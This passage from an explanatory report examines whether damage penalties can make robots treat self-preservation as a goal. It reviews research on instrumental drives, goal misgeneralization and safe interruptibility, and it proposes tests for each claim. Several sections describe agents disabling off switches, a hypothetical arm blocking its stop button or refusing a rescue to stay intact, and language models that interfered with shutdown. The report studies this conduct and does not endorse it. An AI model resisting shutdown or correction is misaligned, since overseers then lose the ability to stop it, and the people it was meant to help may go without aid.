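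In people, fear sometimes returns after successful exposure therapy. One explanation is that exposure creates a new memory of safety that competes with the old memory of danger. Yamamori and Robinson cite a rodent study in which removing the threat gradually, rather than all at once, made fear less likely to return. The robot with a single estimate for each route doesn't have this problem, because safe trips overwrite the old value, but a robot with a separate memory for danger might have it.

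The robot may not have to make every trip itself, because it could also update its estimate from another robot's trips along the repaired route, if the two are alike enough for the results to apply. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a patient who learned from watching others in a similar way. She avoided coffee shops because she thought everyone there dressed well and would mock her clothes. She stood outside one for an hour and saw that most customers dressed casually, which gave her the courage to start going in.

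Another proposal is to let the influence of past harm fade as the robot becomes more certain, like the flexible weight of the Pavlovian model in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*. Fading alone wouldn't send the wheeled robot back, though. In the Pavlovian model, the ordinary value estimates include punishments too, so the short route would still be worth −5 when the extra caution had gone. Fading could work if the robot stored rewards and punishments separately. Suppose it remembers that the short route earns 10 points and carries a punishment of 15, which it multiplies by a weight w. It would return to the short route once

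10 − 15w > 6

This happens when w falls below about 0.27. But if w falls because the robot has learned to predict the detour well, w will fall whether or not anyone has fixed the plate. The robot needs a separate measure of certainty for each route, and its certainty about the short route should decrease the longer it avoids that route.

Engineers can retrain a frozen policy in a simulator that includes the repair. The training should cover the dangers that remain, because it could otherwise weaken the robot's avoidance of them. If the robot permanently stores dangerous experiences, as in the intrinsic-fear method, engineers must also remove the outdated ones, because safe trips along the repaired route would never correct its danger model.

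Designers could avoid some of this retraining by giving the policy an input that shows whether each route is open or closed, and training it with both settings. A technician who repairs the plate would then change the setting. The rats trained for 20 days responded to a similar cue. During extinction, when the shocks had stopped, a barrier kept them off the platform. When the researchers later put the barrier in another corner and left the platform accessible, the rats avoided less, apparently because the barrier had come to signal safety.

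These remedies all depend on someone knowing that the avoidance exists. Engineers could record how often the robot uses each route and check the record after every repair. If the robot still avoids the short route a week after the technician fixed the plate, a few supervised trips would show whether the route is still dangerous.

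## Whether damage avoidance can become a goal of its own

The wheeled robot that keeps taking its detour has an outdated estimate of one route. Some researchers have a more serious worry, that a robot could come to treat staying undamaged as a goal in itself and pursue it against the wishes of the people in charge. For example, it might refuse a risky rescue or keep an operator away from its stop button.

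### Habit, apparent aim or plan

People who say that a robot "wants" to avoid damage may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Example on the lifting arm | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has a habit of avoiding damage | The arm swings wide of the table edge | It makes the same movement wherever it meets the familiar cue, even after the table has gone |
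| The robot acts in new situations as if staying intact were its aim | A hot pipe now runs past the base, so the arm stops carrying crates close to its body | It finds unfamiliar ways to stay undamaged, even when they cost it reward |
| The robot represents staying intact as an aim and plans for it | The arm moves a loose crate aside before a lift that could bring it down | It takes a step that pays off only by preventing later damage, the first time it has the chance, and changing its internal estimate of damage changes the plan |

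A habit is enough to explain the detour. Miller's rats were more flexible, because they learned a new action, turning the wheel, in response to a fear they already had. But even flexible behaviour doesn't prove planning, since a large enough set of trained reactions can look much the same from outside.

### Self-preservation as a means to other ends

The best-known argument for concern is about a robot that plays chess, and it doesn't involve damage penalties. Omohundro (2008) opens with this robot and warns that, without special precautions, it will resist being turned off. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains why. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so a future in which someone unplugs it scores very low. A robot that chooses its actions by their expected score will therefore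 try to prevent this, even though survival isn't part of its goal.

Omohundro extends the argument to damage, which would also leave the robot playing fewer games. On this view, a lifting arm that earns points only for delivering crates already has a reason to protect itself, and a damage penalty adds to it. He also argues that the chess robot would resist being retrained to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. An arm that reasoned this way might resist retraining meant to correct avoidance it no longer needs.

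The argument assumes a robot that can predict what follows from being unplugged and that cares about the distant future. Many trained controllers take very little of the future into account. Suppose the arm earns 1 unit a second, makes 50 decisions a second and has a discount factor of 0.99. Each decision earns 0.02 units, so the arm's entire future is worth

0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 units

A stop of 5 seconds lasts 250 decisions and takes away

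2 × (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) ≈ 1.84 units

Destroying the arm takes away all 2. As this arm calculates value, destruction is hardly worse than a five-second pause, so the loss of future deliveries gives it almost no extra incentive to avoid destruction. A robot that planned over months would assign the two very different values.

Omohundro also starts from a robot that already has a goal, which leaves open what goal a trained network would have. Hubinger and colleagues took up that question in 2019. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) draw on their work in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointing out that a network trained on a reward may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward instead of the reward itself. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with mesa-optimization, in which the trained network runs its own search and may rank the options by a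 different objective from the designers'. A robot that searched for plans and ranked them by how intact they left it would fit the third claim.

### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally. In goal misgeneralization, a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. They expect this to happen only if the training is varied enough to teach solid skills and if something else accompanies the reward in training but not in the new situation.

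They trained agents on simple video games, then changed one feature of each game:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end |
| Maze, first version | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
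| Maze, second version | The agent must reach a yellow line | The maze contains a red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The agent in the game Keys and Chests is the closest parallel to a robot that guards its body. It earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect keys even though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

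An intact body helps a robot deliver crates but brings no reward by itself, just as a key is useful only for what it opens. If damage was the main obstacle to deliveries during training, the robot might keep protecting itself in situations where this no longer helps.

These agents did more than repeat memorised movements, since they found their way through levels they had never seen. Langosco and colleagues also tested this distinction directly on a small grid. For each path an agent took, they compared the explanation that it was heading for a particular square with the explanation that it was following a fixed rule that tied each position to a move. When an agent competently went to where the goal used to be, the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. When an agent got stuck after starting from a new position, the probability was 6.7%. The calculation quickly becomes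 impractical in larger environments.

The results support the second claim for goals unrelated to damage, but they don't support the third. The video-game agents were feedforward networks, which keep no memory from one moment to the next, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Examining the CoinRun agent's value function didn't reveal a single clear aim either. The function gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the team made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. An engineer who relied on the value function to infer the agent's goal would have mispredicted its behavior.

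### When staying intact and obeying part ways

Suppose the lifting arm loses 10 points for damage in training, and no operator ever asks it to do anything that would damage it. The goals "avoid damage" and "do what the operator wants" then lead to the same action in every run, so we can't tell from the training record which goal the arm has learned.

Avoiding damage can conflict with what people want a warehouse robot arm to do. An operator may want the arm to hold a fallen shelf off a trapped person until its motor burns out. An engineer may want to run an old arm until it breaks, to find out which part fails first.

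The arm may refuse because its designers set the rewards badly. If the rescue earns 5 points and a burnt-out motor loses 10, refusing gives the higher score, and the arm has learned what its designers taught it. But if the rescue earns 1,000 points and the arm still refuses, it scores badly on the same reward it was trained with, which is goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues draw this distinction in general terms. Designers can correct the first problem by changing the point values, but correcting the second requires different training situations.

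A few such situations may help a lot. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin. For the lifting arm, 2% of 10,000 simulated runs would be 200 runs in which an operator asks for something damaging and obeying earns more than refusing. A robot might need a larger share of these runs than a game does, and the designers would still have to work out which conflicts to include.

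### What a penalty leaves behind in the policy

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained agent won't usually make reward its main aim, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button each time an AI puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It doesn't strengthen plans to get the button pressed, because such plans played no part in earning the reward. So the AI may later learn what the button does and still have no reason to press it.

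By the same reasoning, a heat penalty makes some motor commands less likely and others more likely, without giving the robot the aim of avoiding penalties. Turner adds that selection for something doesn't automatically produce agents that pursue it. For example, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly pursue other things.

Langosco and colleagues use the same example differently. They point out that the other things people pursue, such as food and love, helped their ancestors to have children. Turner agrees that an agent can come to aim at something that accompanied its reward, and staying intact would have accompanied the lifting arm's reward throughout training. The argument therefore gives reason to doubt that the arm would disable its damage sensor to escape the penalty, but little reason to doubt that it would aim to guard its body. An experimenter could distinguish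 the two aims by giving the arm a switch that silences the sensor, which only an arm that aimed to avoid the penalty should use.

A better reason to doubt the third claim is that most motor controllers are too simple for it. A small controller receives joint angles, speeds and perhaps temperatures, and sends out joint commands. None of its inputs represents an off switch. It also can't learn about one from experience, because nobody switches it off during its simulated training, and it stops running when someone cuts the power to the real robot.

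Simulated runs that end when the robot falls are a partial exception. Ending the run also ends the reward, so the controller learns to avoid movements that lead to a fall. This can produce a habit, and perhaps the flexible self-protection described in the second claim, but neither requires the controller to have any notion of being switched off.

The objection is much weaker for a robot directed by a large general model. Such a model learns from a great deal of text, including descriptions of robots, damage and off switches, before anyone connects it to a robot. It could infer that an arm without power cannot deliver crates, which is the step Omohundro's argument requires. In the essay, Turner mainly discusses training methods that adjust a policy directly and says that language models pretrained this way still need separate analysis.

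Whether a damage penalty gives such a robot a goal of self-preservation also depends on which part the penalty trains. If the general model only chooses the jobs and a small controller moves the joints, a heat penalty may train only the controller. Any such goal in the general model would then have to come from its other training. Damage penalties are a greater concern when engineers use them to train the general model itself.

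### A stop as a hidden penalty

Using only fixed reflexes doesn't remove the problem, because any policy that trains with a reflex can learn to avoid triggering it. Suppose each stop delays the arm by 5 seconds, during which it would have earned 1 unit of reward per second. Without discounting, the policy has the same incentive to avoid a stop as if its designers had subtracted 5 units for each one.

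This incentive can be useful. If the arm loses half a unit by easing the torque but lowers the chance of a stop from 30% to 10%, it avoids losing 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit on average, so it learns to keep its motor cooler. But if the arm also loses half a unit by pushing a crate in front of the stop button, and this lowers the chance of a stop by the same amount, it gains just as much. It could learn to do this if it can reach the button and happens to block it during training.

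Earlier work fits this account. In Maass's simulated fleet, the lost earnings after a write-off had much the same effect as a damage penalty, and Wu and colleagues expect filter interventions to affect their robots similarly.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example in which people shut a robot down without intending it as a punishment. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors or 1 point for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Fetching therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, even ignoring the time it takes to go outside. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider fetching more important.

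Designers could compensate the robot for the reward it loses at each stop, as Armstrong had proposed earlier. In the five-second example, the compensation would be 5 units. If the designers gave 6, the arm would gain a unit from every stop and might start to seek stops out. A fixed amount would also be wrong whenever the arm was collecting reward faster or slower than usual. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving the interrupted runs out of the training data is likely to bias the robot in other ways.

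### Learning rules that ignore stops

Orseau and Armstrong's own solution is to treat a stop as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. They call a robot "safely interruptible" if, despite repeated stops, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever stop it again. Some common training methods already have this property. Q-learning does, but a similar method called Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa replaces the "max" term in Q-learning's target with the value of the action actually taken:

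y = r + γQ(s′, action actually taken)

An example with the same numbers as one of their proofs shows the effect. Suppose the lifting arm can fill a near shelf for 0.9 points a crate or a far shelf for 1 point. At the far shelf, a supervisor stops every second lift half the time, and a stopped lift earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5 per lift, the choices are worth:

- near shelf: 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8
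- far shelf without stops: 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2
- far shelf with stops: at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

Sarsa includes the effect of the supervisor's stops when it estimates the value of working at the far shelf, so the arm moves to the near shelf, where the supervisor doesn't stop it. Q-learning leaves the stops out of its estimate, so the arm stays at the far shelf.

The difference comes from how each rule handles a stopped lift. The program records "stop" as the action, so the missing reward lowers the estimate for stopping, not for lifting. When Q-learning then updates the previous lift, its "max" term uses the value of the best available action, even though the supervisor prevented that action. Sarsa uses the value of the actual stop, so part of the lost reward also lowers the estimate for the choice of shelf. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by having it update with an action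 drawn from its own policy instead of the forced stop.

The result depends on how the program records a stop. If it records an attempted lift with zero reward, Q-learning will also assign a low value to lifts at the far shelf.

The proofs also require that stops don't happen every time, because the robot has to find out what would have followed without them. In one version, the probability of a stop on the nth visit to a situation is

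1 − 1/√n

This gives 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. A real temperature cutoff has to work every time, so it doesn't meet this condition. Engineers could let a simulated cutoff occasionally fail during training and keep the real one fully reliable.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any computable, deterministic environment. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a highly intelligent agent must resist being shut down. But no computer could run it, so the proof shows only that high intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to resistance.

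They leave open whether all methods that search directly for a good policy can have the same property. The question matters for robots because many controllers learn from the total reward they actually collect. A stop that lowers this total would probably discourage the actions that led up to it.

### Ignoring stops and ignoring damage

A policy learned by ignoring every stop might be a poor policy for hardware. If the lifting arm learned as though its temperature cutoff didn't exist, its training would provide no incentive to reduce the torque at 78 °C unless it included a separate penalty for heat.

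Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found this trade-off in two simulated grid tasks. In the first, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky on the route gave a small reward but made many later moves random, which stood for damage that the agent does to itself. The team trained four kinds of agent, with 15 runs each:

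| Learning rule | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the correction | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and favour those that collect the most reward. Like ordinary Sarsa, they take account of every change to the agent's actions, whether it comes from a supervisor or from whisky, while the other two methods ignore both kinds of change. The corrected Sarsa was less stable than it appears in the table, because individual runs switched between strategies late in training.

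Langlois and Everitt conclude that an agent can behave well in both tasks if its designers choose how to record each kind of event. On the lifting arm, the designers could log an operator's stop as a forced action, which Q-learning ignores. They could log a weakened motor as a change in the world, by recording the policy's command and the poor movement that followed. An arm trained with Q-learning would then learn to avoid weakening the motor without learning to interfere with the stop button. A temperature cutoff could be logged either way, depending on whether the designers want the policy to anticipate it.

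### Whether any robot has resisted a stop

The studies of Olaf, the heat-aware A1 and Go2 robots and SafeFall report no case of a robot that resisted being stopped because training had penalised damage. But these teams measured temperatures, endurance and impact forces and didn't set out to test for resistance, so their results don't rule it out. The closest demonstration is Langlois and Everitt's off-switch simulation, in which agents disabled the switch to protect their task reward, without any damage penalty. In experiments, some large language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but this doesn't show that penalties for physical damage would do the same to robots.

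### A test for the three claims

A team could test the claims by training two groups of general models to control a simulated arm, one with a damage penalty and one without.

To test for a habit, the team would move the familiar cue. If red tape marked the table edge in training, the team would put the tape on open floor and leave the real edge unmarked but visible. An arm that has only a habit would avoid the tape and hit the table.

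The second test would make the arm choose between staying intact and earning more reward. In training, the arm would learn that it loses 1 point for a scratch and earns a 3-point bonus for an urgent delivery. The team would then give it an urgent delivery on an unfamiliar route that is certain to scratch it. An arm that pursues reward should accept the scratch and gain 2 points. An arm that avoids the hazard and gives up the bonus is acting as if staying intact were its goal.

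To test for planning, the team would first let the arm discover that a lever disconnects its stop button, in a session with no rewards and no damage. Later, a message would announce that a stop is coming. The team would vary what the stop costs in reward and whether it would make the arm fall and bend a joint:

| | The stop costs no reward | The stop costs 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| **The stop does no damage** | Pulling the lever suggests an aversion to stops in general | Pulling it suggests protection of reward |
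| **The stop bends a joint** | Pulling it suggests protection of the body | Pulling it could mean either |

The columns stay separate only if a bent joint doesn't reduce the reward the arm can earn afterwards. Only the first pull should count, because later ones could be habit. Each of the four conditions therefore needs its own set of freshly trained arms, perhaps 20 from each group. If arms trained without the penalty pull the lever 5% of the time, the probability that at least 5 of 20 arms would pull it by chance is about one in 400.

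The team would also have to search the network for a signal that rises when the arm is about to be damaged, then suppress that signal just after the message. If the arm no longer pulls the lever but still lifts crates normally, its plan probably depended on a representation of damage. Finding the signal without changing it wouldn't be enough, as the CoinRun agent's misleading value function showed. The team couldn't run the lever test on a small motor controller, because it has no input for the message.
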